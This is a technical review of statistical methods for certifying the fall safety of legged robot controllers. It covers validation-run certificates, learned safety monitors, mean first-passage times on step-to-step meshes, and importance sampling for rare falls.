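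The bound also applies to an average that weights every remaining centre equally. In one of the speed-change tests, a robot fell in 3 of 10 trials when going from 0.2 to 0.8 m/s. Suppose that this speed change is one of 36 centres in a map and has a 30% fall probability, while the other centres have none. The average is 0.8%, well below the 2% limit, and 342 runs would pass without a fall about 6% of the time. The certificate would then be correct, but a robot that made only that speed change would fall in 30% of its runs.

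The map becomes less informative about individual cells as dimensions are added. Six values in each of six dimensions give 46,656 centres, but the final check still takes only 342 runs, which cover fewer than 1% of them. The bound on the average remains valid, but the map's detailed outline depends mostly on which conditions the earlier runs happened to test.

The certificate covers only the 10 seconds that each rollout lasts. After one run, the robot's condition is no longer a random draw from the list of centres. If a controller tends to drift towards the few bad cells that the bound permits, the next 10 seconds could be much more dangerous than the first. Leaving the operating space also doesn't count as a failure. The procedure records the robot's last condition inside the space until the robot returns. The certificate is therefore much weaker than a guarantee of forward invariance.

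Even taken at face value, 2% per run is a high fall rate, equivalent to about seven falls an hour under a constant hazard. To reach one fall per 1,000 hours with β = 0.001, the final check would need about 2.5 million consecutive fall-free runs. A single fall would restart the count and delete part of the map, even if the region where it happened met the target. Pruning works well when falls cluster in clearly bad conditions, but poorly when rare falls are scattered across good ones.

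In *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) used a smaller value, ε = 0.001 at 90% confidence, which requires 2,302 runs in the final check. They mapped when two simulated wheeled robots could avoid colliding. The safe region they found by testing was smaller than the theory behind the robots' controller predicted, especially where the robots were heading towards each other. The theory assumed continuous control, but the controller acted only every tenth of a second.

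### Does the confidence level survive the restarts?

The algorithm stops at the first unbroken series of 342 successes, however many series it has to start. A map with a fall probability above 2% has at most a 0.1% chance of passing any one series, but the chance that the algorithm eventually accepts such a map can be higher because it may try many series. The proof in the driving paper treats the runs after the map's last change as a fresh validation test, but the algorithm identifies that change as the last only because a long series of successes followed it.

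With 116 failed runs, there can be up to 117 series, not counting restarts caused by newly discovered conditions. A union bound adds up the error probabilities of all the series:

117 × 0.001 ≈ 12%.

On this calculation, the stated 99.9% confidence drops to about 88%.

The union bound is too pessimistic, though, because testing a nearly acceptable map takes many runs. A map with a fall probability just above 2% takes about 50 runs on average to produce a fall, so 117 such series would take nearly 6,000 runs, not 619. Most of the failed series must have come from much worse maps, which have almost no chance of passing. At a fall probability of 5%, the chance of 342 straight successes is about 1 in 40 million.

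A sharper bound compares each series' chance of passing with the number of runs it uses. If the map's fall probability is p and N = 342, a series passes with probability (1 − p)^N and lasts (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p runs on average. The ratio of the first quantity to the second is

p(1 − p)^N / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

For p of at least 0.02, this is largest at p = 0.02, where it is about 0.00002. The probability of certifying a bad map is therefore at most 0.00002 times the expected total number of runs. Taking the observed average of 619 as that expectation gives

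0.00002 × 619 ≈ 1.2%.

This also accounts for restarts caused by newly discovered conditions, which end a series early but don't help it pass. The restarts weaken the guarantee by a factor of about 12 rather than 117, leaving a confidence of roughly 98.8%.

A modest increase in the required number of consecutive successes, from 342 to 578, would restore β = 0.001 even under the crude union bound for 117 series. The algorithm for the wheeled robots already lowers β each time it refines the grid, but not when it restarts on the same grid.

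### Scoring a planned motion before the robot makes it

Ahn, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification for Legged Robots*, train a function that estimates the probability that a robot will stay safe, given its current state and the next stretch of its planned motion. The function is meant to assess a particular movement before the robot makes it, which a map of speeds and slopes can't do.

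The training data come from simulated rollouts cut into short segments. Every segment of a safe rollout gets an unsafety score of 0. In a failed rollout, a segment that begins R time steps before the failure scores 0.99^R, which is 0.90 at 10 steps and 0.37 at 100 steps. An algorithm then places segments with similar tracking errors and similar scores close together on a two-dimensional chart. A neural network learns to place new state-and-plan pairs on the same chart.

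A grid divides the chart into cells, and each cell gets three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the motion is safe, belief that it is unsafe, and uncertainty. The initial uncertainty is 0.3. When all the segments in a cell have this same uncertainty, the formula for combining them reduces to

belief in safety = 0.7 × (1 − average unsafety score).

The function's output doesn't depend on the number of segments. A cell with five safe segments, the minimum for an estimate, gets the same 70% as a cell with 5,000. By contrast, the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence would limit the failure probability to 45% after five independent successes and to 0.06% after 5,000. The output is therefore a useful score for comparing motions but not a certificate.

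The method then adjusts the scores using data from the real robot, and relies less on the simulated data where the two disagree. In the experiments, the "real" robot was a second simulation with heavier limbs, joint friction and sensor noise. The controllers were model-based, not learned.

In one test, a simulated Laikago quadruped kept its balance after a 7.5 kg ball hit it at 2.7 m/s. When a 10 kg ball hit it at 3.8 m/s, the estimated probability of staying safe dropped below a threshold of 0.6, and the robot took a recovery step that prevented a fall.

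In another, the function predicted whether the humanoid Atlas could reach each of 1,000 random targets without falling, colliding or exceeding its joint limits. According to the paper's text, it correctly classified 95.2% of safe targets and 98.7% of unsafe ones. Those rates don't match the counts in the conference version, *Data-Driven Safety Verification and Explainability for Whole-Body Manipulation and Locomotion*, which are 851 hits, 7 misses, 11 false alarms and 131 correct rejections. If a hit is a safe target classified as safe, and a false alarm is an unsafe target classified as safe, the counts give rates of 99.2% and 92.3%.

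These counts can still support a certificate. The function approved 862 targets, 11 of which proved unsafe. If the targets were drawn independently and were not used in training, the exact binomial upper bound on the failure probability of an approved motion is about 2.1%, with 95% confidence.

### Later work on humanoids

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of predicting safety from rollouts to learned humanoid controllers. They train a network to predict whether a Unitree G1 could make an emergency stop from its current state without falling or hitting anything. They label states by simulating the stop, then gather more data where the network makes large errors. Most of the failures in their task were upper-body collisions, not falls.

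At its most cautious setting, the monitor recognised 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but wrongly flagged 38% of safe ones. In a separate test, higher ground friction cut the share of unsafe states recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%. Sun and colleagues argue that detection above 99% satisfies the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2, one of the graded reliability levels used in industrial safety. But their percentages are point estimates, and the states aren't independent trials because many come from the same walks.

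*λ-Reachability* (2026) trains a network to predict how close a G1 under a given walking controller will come to losing its balance, judged by its body height and orientation. The paper checks the predictions against finite rollouts and acknowledges that labels from such rollouts can be biased, because a robot still upright when the rollout ends might have fallen a moment later.

The mapping study's first author has since worked on making robot tests repeatable. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) reports hardware push tests of Digit. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2025) tests a G1 walking controller trained by reinforcement learning, but measures how closely it followed speed commands, not where it fell. On a scale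 from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.47 in simulation and 0.39 on the physical robot. Two hardware tests a week apart, of 240 and 222 trials, gave the same result. Each estimate is guaranteed with 95% confidence to be within 0.078 of the true average, a margin that suits a tracking error but is far too wide for the probability of a rare fall.

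## Computing the expected number of steps before a fall

A certificate for 10-second runs gives little information about a robot that walks all day. Another approach is to calculate how the robot's state changes from one footstep to the next, then use that to find the average number of steps before it falls, called the mean first-passage time. Byl and Tedrake (2009) calculated this for two very simple walking machines in *Metastable Walking Machines*, and later researchers extended the method to learned controllers.

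### From one footstep to the next

A step-to-step map, also called a Poincaré map, looks at the robot once per step, for example each time a foot lands, and skips the motion in between. If x_n is the robot's state at step n and w_n is the disturbance during that step, then

x_(n+1) = f(x_n, w_n).

The controller is part of f, so the method works the same way for learned and hand-designed controllers. If the controller stores past readings, x has to include that memory. In Byl and Tedrake's examples, the disturbance is the slope of the ground, drawn independently at each step from the same distribution.

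A computer can't handle infinitely many states, so the analyst picks a finite set of representative ones, called a mesh. State 1 represents all fallen states and is absorbing, meaning that the robot never leaves it. The analyst then models walking as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each entry T_ij of the chain's transition matrix T is the probability that a robot in state i will be in state j one step later.

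To fill in row i, the analyst starts the simulator in state i, simulates one step under each possible disturbance, and adds that disturbance's probability to the entry for the state where the robot ends up. A very rare slope takes one simulated step, just like a common one, so the analyst doesn't have to wait for it to occur by chance. The method therefore avoids the limit on black-box testing, but it assumes that the analyst knows the probability of every disturbance and that all states represented by the same mesh point behave alike.

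### The mean first-passage time

Let m_i be the expected number of steps before a fall, counting the step on which the robot falls, for a robot that starts in state i. For the fallen state, m₁ = 0. From any other state, the robot takes one step and then has the expected number remaining from wherever it lands:

m_i = 1 + Σ T_ij m_j, with j running over the upright states.

Let T̂ be the matrix T without the row and column of the fallen state, I the identity matrix and **1** a column of ones. The equations then become m = **1** + T̂m, or (I − T̂)m = **1**, so

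m = (I − T̂)⁻¹**1**.

The inverse exists as long as a fall is possible, sooner or later, from every upright state.

Saglam (2015), in *Tractable Quantification of Metastability for Robust Bipedal Locomotion*, illustrates such chains with three states, which can stand for walking, stumbling and having fallen. Suppose a walking robot stumbles on 1% of its steps, and a stumbling robot falls on its next step 1% of the time and otherwise recovers. Then

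m_walk = 1 + 0.99 m_walk + 0.01 m_stumble
m_stumble = 1 + 0.99 m_walk.

The solution is 10,100 steps from normal walking and 10,000 from a stumble.

The starting state makes little difference here, and an eigenvalue of T shows why. The largest eigenvalue is always 1 and belongs to the fallen state. The second largest, λ₂, is the largest eigenvalue of T̂. If we follow many robots and look only at those still upright, their distribution over the upright states soon settles into a fixed shape φ, called the metastable distribution. Another step preserves this shape but shrinks the number of upright robots by the factor λ₂:

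φT̂ = λ₂φ.

Each robot therefore survives the next step with probability λ₂. The probability that it falls on exactly the nth step from then on is λ₂^(n−1)(1 − λ₂), and the average of n under this distribution is

M = 1/(1 − λ₂).

In the example, λ₂ is about 0.999901 and M is about 10,099. The third eigenvalue, λ₃, determines how quickly the robot's starting state stops mattering. M summarises the robot well only if the starting state stops mattering long before a typical fall.

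The same eigenvalue gives the fall probability for a walk of n steps, p = 1 − λ₂ⁿ. Even with a mean of 10,099 steps, the robot has a 1% chance of falling within about the first 100 steps and a 63% chance of falling before it reaches the mean. *First Passage Value* (2014) extends the calculation from the mean to the variability of the outcome.

Byl and Tedrake call this kind of walking metastable, a term physicists use for conditions that last a long time but are certain to end. A fall is certain because the noise is unbounded. Under a Gaussian distribution of slopes, any slope can occur, so there is always some chance of a sequence that makes the robot fall. If the chance of a fall within the next k steps is at least δ from every state, the chance of surviving nk steps is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. If the disturbances are bounded, some robots may never fall, in which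 case λ₂ = 1 and the mean number of steps before a fall is infinite.

### The rimless wheel

Byl and Tedrake's simplest example is a rimless wheel, a set of spokes around a central mass that rolls downhill from spoke to spoke. Each spoke acts like a leg. The wheel has no controller, and when a spoke is vertical, the only state that matters is the rotation speed ω. For spokes of length L separated by an angle α, on a slope γ, the speed ω′ at the next vertical position satisfies

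ω′² = cos²α [ω² + (2g/L)(1 − cos(α/2 + γ))] − (2g/L)(1 − cos(α/2 − γ)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The term in square brackets is the squared speed just before the next spoke hits the ground, after the mass has tipped forward and down. The factor cos²α is the share of kinetic energy left after the impact. With eight spokes, α is 45° and the wheel loses half its energy at each impact. The last term is the cost of lifting the mass over the new spoke. If the right side isn't positive, the wheel fails to get over, which counts as a failure.

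On a constant slope of 8°, a wheel with one-metre spokes settles at 1.21 radians per second and rolls forever. Byl and Tedrake then drew the slope at each step from a nearly Gaussian distribution with a mean of 8° and a standard deviation of 1.5°, cut off 10° either side of the mean. Their mesh had 250 speeds from 0.01 to 2.5 radians per second, plus the failed state, and they calculated one step from each speed for each of 601 slopes. When the new speed fell between two mesh speeds, they split its probability between the two according to how close each was.

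The second eigenvalue was 0.999998446, which gives

M = 1/0.000001554 ≈ 643,600 steps.

(The rounded figure shown gives 643,500.) The result hardly depends on the initial speed. The third eigenvalue was about 0.5, so the initial speed's influence roughly halves with each step.

The return map helps explain how failures occur. A wheel rolling at its steady speed fails on the next step only if the slope is below about 0.07°, which is 5.3 standard deviations below the mean and happens about once in 16 million steps. The actual failure rate is about 25 times higher because the wheel often rolls somewhat slower than its steady speed, and a less extreme slope can then stop it. Byl and Tedrake found that most failures happen suddenly, from speeds at which the wheel often rolls, rather than after it has slowed almost to a stop.

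The mesh took about 150,000 one-step calculations. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1.554 in a million by counting failures would take about 1.9 million steps without a failure. The advantage grows as failures get rarer, because the same mesh can be used to calculate the much longer mean times to failure on smoother ground. Byl and Tedrake could calculate mean times up to about 10¹⁴ steps. Beyond that, rounding errors in the software made the eigenvalue unreliable.

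### Compass-gait walkers

The compass gait, which is closer to a biped, has two rigid legs joined at the hip and can also walk downhill without motors. Two leg angles and two rotation speeds describe its state, but Byl and Tedrake reduced these to three numbers by calculating every state as though the feet stood on the average slope. On an average slope of 4° with a standard deviation of 0.5°, the mean first-passage time was about 180,000 steps. A walker with its mass distributed differently lasted about 20 steps on average on the same terrain. When the standard deviation was 1°, the first walker's mean time dropped sharply, though the paper gives it as 390 steps in one place and about 20 in another.

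Unlike the wheel, this walker is very sensitive to its starting state. From a good range of starting states, the expected time before a fall is close to the average, but outside that range the walker falls within a few steps.

Byl and Tedrake also gave a compass-gait walker a hip motor and a fixed push from the trailing foot, and searched for the controller with the longest mean first-passage time. On level ground with random height changes of standard deviation 1 cm per step, the best controller that didn't use the height of the next step lasted about 76 steps on average, while one that did lasted about 12,000.

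### Meshing only the states a robot reaches

A uniform grid is impossible for a robot with many joints, but a walking robot visits only a small part of its state space. Saglam therefore grows the mesh from a single good state. The algorithm simulates one step from that state under every disturbance and adds any resulting state that is farther than a chosen threshold from all those already in the mesh. It then repeats the process from each added state until no more states qualify.

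The thesis applies this to a simulated five-link biped, which has a torso, two thighs and two shins and moves only in a vertical plane. Its state has ten dimensions, but under the hand-designed controllers, the states just before each footfall lie close to a two-dimensional surface. Meshes of 372, 5,470 and 77,329 states gave almost the same mean times to a fall over a wide range of terrain.

Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, meshed the state space of a five-link biped under two learned controllers. The robot weighs 70 kg, stands 1.6 m tall and has motors at the hips and knees. Both controllers learned by PPO to walk forwards as fast as possible, with a small penalty for effort, but only the second was pushed at random during training. Each transition in the mesh runs from one landing of the left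 foot to the next, so a "step" in their results is a full gait cycle of two footsteps and lasts about half a second.

The first test used four kinds of push. Each applied a force of 1,000 N to the torso, forwards or backwards, at one of two moments in the gait cycle. The force lasted 0.008 seconds, so it would change the speed of a 70 kg body by only 0.11 m/s. Talele and Byl later tried 20 kinds of push on the second controller, some stronger than any in its training.

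| Controller | Kinds of push | Gait cycles with a push | Mesh states | Mean gait cycles before a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without pushes | 4 | 60% | 28,757 | 32 |
| Trained without pushes | 4 | 20% | 28,757 | 117 |
| Trained with pushes | 4 | 60% | 857 | 10,467 |
| Trained with pushes | 20 | 2% | 20,660 | 4,900 |
| Trained with pushes | 16, none in the first 0.1 s of the cycle | 2% | part of the 20,660 | 958,000 |

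The first controller lasted 32 gait cycles, or about 16 seconds, under frequent pushes, and about a minute under rarer ones. In both cases it fell after roughly 20 pushes on average. Training with pushes made the mean time to a fall more than 300 times longer and the mesh 34 times smaller. The best result in the table, 958,000 gait cycles, is about 133 hours of walking, well short of 1,000 hours per fall.

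Once the mesh exists, recalculating the result for different push probabilities takes no further simulation. Talele and Byl used this to examine combinations of pushes. The second controller's mean time before a fall was infinite with only forward or only backward pushes of 600 N. It dropped to 32,260 gait cycles when both kinds could occur, so testing each direction separately would have missed these falls.

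An infinite result means the mesh contains no path to the fallen state. It doesn't prove that the robot can't fall, because the calculation replaces each landing state with a nearby mesh state, and the next push could make the robot fall from the actual state but not from the mesh state.

### Small errors in λ₂

The mean time depends on the tiny difference between λ₂ and 1, so a small error in λ₂ can greatly change the mean time. For the wheel, raising λ₂ by one millionth would increase the mean time from 643,600 steps to 1.8 million, while lowering λ₂ by the same amount would reduce it to about 392,000.

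*Stochastic Stability Analysis of Legged Locomotion Using Unscented Transformation* (Er and Ankaralı, 2022) estimates the eigenvalue λ₂ for a simulated hopping robot by simulating a few carefully chosen disturbances from each state and fitting a Gaussian distribution to the results. This method needed 660 simulations and gave λ₂ = 0.9877, while a thorough calculation with 6.6 million gave 0.9917. The two values differ by only 0.4%, but the corresponding mean times before a fall are about 81 and 120 hops. A Gaussian fit is particularly risky for rare falls because the answer depends on the tails of the distribution, where the fit is least reliable.

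The mesh also introduces errors. Splitting a result between neighbouring mesh points adds a little artificial randomness. Byl and Tedrake believe this, if anything, makes their mean times too short, so the times are lower bounds. They tested a passive compass-gait walker on a constant slope, where it should never fall, and found λ₂ equal to 1 within rounding error. This supports their view but doesn't prove it for other robots. Saglam assigns each result to a single mesh state, as do Talele and Byl, which could move the robot either closer to a fall or farther from one. For a rimless wheel on slopes averaging 7°, two of Saglam's meshes gave mean times to a fall of 17.9 million and 21 million steps.

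Direct simulation can check the method only when falls are common. For one controller, Saglam's mesh predicted a mean of 637, 168, 66 and 34 steps before a fall on four increasingly rough terrains. Simulating 10,000 walks on each terrain gave averages of 633, 171, 68 and 35. On smoother ground, the mesh predicted 1.8 billion steps for the same controller, too many to check by simulation. Agreement at a few hundred steps is encouraging, but a mesh error that adds one false fall per million steps would be too small to detect there and would dominate a result in the billions.

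Mesh errors do more harm when the mesh is used to choose a controller, because the search can favor controllers that score well only because of those errors. Saglam used a mesh of 59,804 states to find the best rule for switching between five controllers, but the rule performed poorly on a finer mesh of 199,358 states. Saglam fixed this by having the search allow for uncertainty about which mesh state the robot was in.

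### Disturbances outside the list

The calculation covers only the disturbances the analyst lists. In Talele and Byl's test with 20 kinds of push, leaving out the four earliest in the gait cycle raised the mean time before a fall from 4,900 to 958,000 cycles. An analyst who hadn't thought of early pushes would have overestimated this time by a factor of nearly 200.

The assumption that disturbances are independent from step to step also matters. Three consecutive slopes of 3° or less will stop a wheel rolling at its steady speed, according to the wheel's return map. Each slope has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of being 3° or less, so three in a row are extremely unlikely if the slopes are independent. But if the ground came in patches three steps long, each with a single slope, the wheel would meet a patch that stops it about once every 7,000 steps, even though the average slope and its standard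 deviation would be unchanged. A mesh can represent such terrain if its state includes the current patch, but that adds dimensions.

### Larger robots

The number of mesh states grows with the dimension of the region the robot reaches. Talele and Byl estimated this dimension by changing the distance threshold. For the first controller, thresholds of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 produced 8,517, 14,891 and 28,757 states, which fits a dimension of about 4.2. Halving the threshold would therefore multiply the number of states by about 19, compared with 4,096 in the full state space, which has 12 independent dimensions. For the second controller, the estimated dimension was about 3.25.

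This suggests training robots to reach fewer states. In *Explicitly Encouraging Low Fractional Dimensional Trajectories Via Reinforcement Learning*, Gillen and Byl (2020) divide the reward by an estimate of the dimension of the robot's motion. But with one version of this reward, 3 of 10 training runs for a two-legged walker ended with a robot that stood still.

The same researchers built meshes for a learned one-legged hopper in *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2020). At the finest resolution in their comparison, combining the modified reward with noise during training cut the average mesh from 2,975 states to 297. For their best hoppers, the reachable dimension fell from 3.83 to 3.16. They added random pushes until two different random sets produced meshes of the same size. This is a sensible check that the set of pushes is large enough, but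 it doesn't guarantee it. These hoppers lasted only about 100 hops on average.

All these learned robots move in a vertical plane. The reachable dimension of a 29-joint humanoid could be much higher than four. Er and Ankaralı avoid a high-dimensional mesh by describing a five-link biped with one number, the rotation speed of its torso, so they need only 115 mesh states. But two robots with the same torso speed can have their legs in different positions, and one may be about to fall while the other is safe.

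Other approaches don't need a mesh. *Metastability for High-Dimensional Walking Systems on Stochastically Rough Terrain* (Benallegue and Laumond, 2013) uses the fact that a walking robot may return to its regular gait many times before it falls, and demonstrates its method on a simulated robot with a high-dimensional state. Byl and Tedrake point out that the mean first-passage time is also the expected total reward of a robot that earns one point per step until it falls. Reinforcement learning methods can estimate this total from experience, even on a physical robot without a model. These methods can handle larger state spaces, but the robot still has to fall, or reach states that lead to falls, before the estimate can reflect them.

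A mean first-passage time computed from a mesh has no confidence level. Its main errors come from merging states and leaving out disturbances. Repeating the calculation would reproduce these errors, so it can't provide a β that bounds the chance of a wrong answer. The analyst would need fresh rollouts of the original simulator to turn the estimate into an (ε, β) certificate.

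## Sampling risky scenarios more often and correcting for it

If a robot falls mainly after large pushes or on bad ground, the tester can make those conditions more common in the simulator than in the nominal distribution, then correct the estimated fall probability for the change. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate a very small fall probability from a few hundred or a few thousand rollouts. It helps much less with certificates, which have to allow for falls in conditions the tester didn't think to emphasise.

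### Weighting each fall

Banuş and colleagues' simulated quadruped fell in 37.8% of rollouts with pushes above 2 m/s. Suppose one rollout in 1,000 at some site includes such a push, and assume for now that smaller pushes never cause a fall. The fall probability is then 0.001 × 0.378 = 0.000378. In 1,000 rollouts from the nominal distribution, the tester can expect one large push and will probably see no fall.

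Now suppose the tester gives half of the rollouts a large push. About 500 of 1,000 rollouts include one, and about 189 end in a fall. Large pushes are 500 times as common in the test as at the site, so each of these falls should count as only 1/500 of a fall:

189 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.000378.

In general, let f(x) be the nominal probability of scenario x (or its density, if scenarios vary continuously), and let q(x) be the probability with which the tester draws it. The importance weight is W(x) = f(x)/q(x). If J_i is 1 when rollout i ends in a fall and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

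p̂ = (1/N) Σ W(x_i) J_i.

The estimate is right on average because q(x) cancels:

Σ q(x) × [f(x)/q(x)] × P(fall | x) = Σ f(x) × P(fall | x) = p.

The only requirement is that q(x) is above zero for every scenario that can occur at the site and could end in a fall.

In the push example, the standard error after 1,000 rollouts is about 6.6% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 616,000 rollouts to match that. The same 1,000 rollouts can also be used to estimate the fall probability at another site without further simulation. If one rollout in 100 there includes a large push, the weight rises to 0.02 and the estimate to 0.00378. But the tester has to know how common large pushes are, and any error in that figure produces the same percentage error in the estimate.

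### When the test misses a way of falling

Now suppose the robot also falls in one of every 4,000 rollouts with a small push. The 7,200 fall-free rollouts that Banuş and colleagues ran with pushes up to 2 m/s don't rule this out, since a robot with that fall rate would complete all of them without falling about one time in six. Because small pushes are so common, these extra falls raise the true fall probability from 0.000378 to 0.000628.

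The test with 500 large and 500 small pushes will usually miss this. In 88% of repetitions, no small push causes a fall, and the estimate stays near 0.000378, 40% too low. The standard error stays near 6.6% because the tester computes it from the falls that did happen. In the other 12%, at least one small push causes a fall. Each such fall has a weight of almost 2, about 1,000 times the weight of a fall from a large push, and a single one raises the estimate to about 0.0024, nearly four times the true value. The estimate is right on average only because many low results balance a few very high ones.

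*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) works through a case with two failure regions, the upper tail of a bell curve beyond 4 standard deviations and the lower tail beyond 4.04. A sampler aimed at the upper tail will almost certainly miss the lower one in 1,000 draws, so the estimate is about 46% too low. If the sampler is the same bell curve shifted to the upper threshold, the calculated standard error is only about 7%. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) finds that when there are four equally likely failure regions and the sampler is aimed at one of them, the estimate settles at a quarter of the true probability, again with a small reported error.

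Repeating the test may not expose the mistake either, because wrong estimates can be consistent with each other. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tests the cross-entropy method on a simulated inverted pendulum that can fall to the left or to the right. The method repeatedly refits the sampling distribution to the worst cases found so far, and it ended up pushing the pendulum in only one direction. Over ten runs of 50,000 samples, its estimates averaged 54% below the true value, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, compared with 99 points for plain sampling.

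Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, propose a remedy that deliberately overestimates the risk. They train a neural network to draw a boundary meant to enclose the failure region, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of landing inside it. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability if no failures lie outside the boundary. They guarantee that none do only if making any input more severe never turns a failure into a success. Legged robots can violate this condition. Weng and colleagues' biped, for example, fell only at the middle of three walking speeds.

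### Learning from weaker versions of a humanoid's controller

A tester who doesn't know which conditions are risky has to learn this from falls, but a good controller falls too rarely to provide enough of them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by using falls from earlier in the controller's training, when it was worse.

Their humanoid, simulated in MuJoCo with 21 degrees of freedom, had to stand rather than walk. A rollout counted as a failure if the head dropped below 0.7 m. Each rollout began from one of about 60 million standing poses recorded from another trained controller. The controller under test had trained for about 300,000 rollouts, and a typical version fell once in 110,000 rollouts. A second set of experiments used a learned driver in the racing simulator TORCS, where the track shape varied and hitting a wall counted as a failure.

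The researchers trained a failure predictor on roughly the last 200,000 rollouts of the humanoid's training. Its inputs were the starting pose, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise training added to the robot's actions. To score a new pose, the predictor finds the 32 most similar poses in the training record and takes a weighted vote on whether they led to a fall. If none of them is very similar, the score moves towards one half, which is high enough to give the unfamiliar pose a good chance of being tested.

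They used the predictor for two tasks. To find a failure, they drew 10,000 random poses, simulated only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated until the humanoid fell. For driving, they drew 1,000 tracks at a time.

To estimate the fall probability, they drew poses from the nominal distribution and kept each one with probability √r(x), where r(x) is its predicted fall probability. A pose with four times the predicted risk was therefore twice as likely to be tested. They weighted each fall by the average of √r over nominal poses, divided by √r(x). Computing this average takes little computation because it doesn't require simulating the robot.

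The square root appears because the starting pose doesn't fully determine the outcome. If h(x) is the true chance of a fall from x, the variance of the estimate depends on Σ f(x)²h(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to f(x)√h(x). If each pose always led to the same outcome, h would be 0 or 1, and the best test would draw only failing poses, in proportion to their nominal probabilities. Every weight would then equal p, so a single rollout would give p exactly, but constructing this test requires already knowing p.

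| Task | System | Rollouts with plain sampling | Rollouts with the predictor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the failure probability within a factor of 3 | Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Estimate the failure probability within a factor of 3 | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

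The two largest savings, 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid, are for finding a single failure. They are medians over five controllers, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the rollout counts. Finding a humanoid failure took 6 minutes of computing time instead of 77 hours, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes, which reduces the time saving to about 61-fold.

The savings are much smaller for estimating the probability than for searching for a fall, because a search needs only one dangerous pose, while an estimate has to cover every kind of pose that leads to a fall. The estimates in the table fell within a factor of three of the true probability in 95% of repetitions. Uesato and colleagues take this as evidence that the predictor covered the failures well. They could check the estimates because they had measured the humanoid's true failure probability with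 20 million plain rollouts, which a tester would normally want to avoid.

The method also assumes that the finished controller fails much as its earlier versions did. If the last stage of training introduces a new kind of fall, the predictor has no examples of it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that when the predictor scores a dangerous pose too low, a limited test will often underestimate the risk. They suggest also running plain sampling and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

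Importance sampling can't help much in the push example with occasional falls after small pushes. The square-root rule assigns 96% of rollouts to small pushes because these are so common, and even this best allocation needs 43% as many rollouts as plain sampling. To reduce the number further, the tester would need to know what distinguishes the rare small pushes that cause falls.

A predictor can still be useful for choosing between controllers. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller saved at different points in training. In plain testing, 36 of the versions never fell, so it couldn't rank those 36. Testing with the predictor picked a version more than three times as reliable. The last version was not the best, since reliability went up and down during training.

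### Putting a ceiling on the weights

A certificate needs a confidence bound on the estimate, and very large weights make that bound hard to obtain. Suppose velocity changes from pushes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and the tester draws them from a narrower bell curve centred on dangerous pushes, with standard deviation s. The variance of the estimate depends on f²/q, where f is the original density and q is the tester's. For a very large velocity change x, this ratio is dominated by e^(−x² + x²/(2s²)), which shrinks as x grows only if s² is above one half. If s is 0.5 m/s and all sufficiently large pushes cause falls, the variance is infinite, even though most test rollouts contain dangerous pushes.

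In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) show that a standard way of fitting a sampling distribution can cause this problem. As failures become rarer, they tend to occupy a narrower region, and the fitted distribution narrows with them. Their method keeps the variance of the estimate finite, though not necessarily small, by requiring every bell curve in the sampling distribution to have more than half the nominal variance. In *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) instead mix in a distribution that makes extreme scenarios more common, and reduce its share as the search proceeds.

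A defensive mixture, which Lorek and colleagues credit to the statistician Tim Hesterberg, puts a fixed ceiling on the weights. A share α of the test scenarios comes from a targeted distribution s(x), and the rest come from the nominal distribution:

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) f(x).

Since q(x) is at least (1 − α) f(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.15, the ceiling is 1.18.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, build a certificate on this ceiling. They start with a set of starting conditions that a simplified model predicts to be safe, and bound the probability of failure from that set in a more realistic simulator. The procedure has four steps:

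1. Search for failures with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untested points and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Most new tests go where the prediction is uncertain and close to the boundary between success and failure. The rest are random, so that the search doesn't get stuck in one place.
2. Draw a simple shape around the region where the model predicts failure, and spread the targeted distribution evenly over it.
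3. Draw N new starting conditions from the defensive mixture, simulate each one, and record Z_i = W(x_i) J_i, which is the weight if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds.
4. Compute the average Z̄ and the sample variance V of these values, then the bound

ε = Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / [3(N − 1)(1 − α)].

This is an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variance observed in the data. Like Hoeffding's inequality, it works for any quantity with known limits, but it is much tighter when the observed variance is small. The last term allows for failures too rare to have shown up in the sample variance. (The theorem as printed extends the square root over both terms, but the proof gives the form above.) The guarantee holds only if the tester fixes the targeted region before step 3, so the tester can't reuse the search data.

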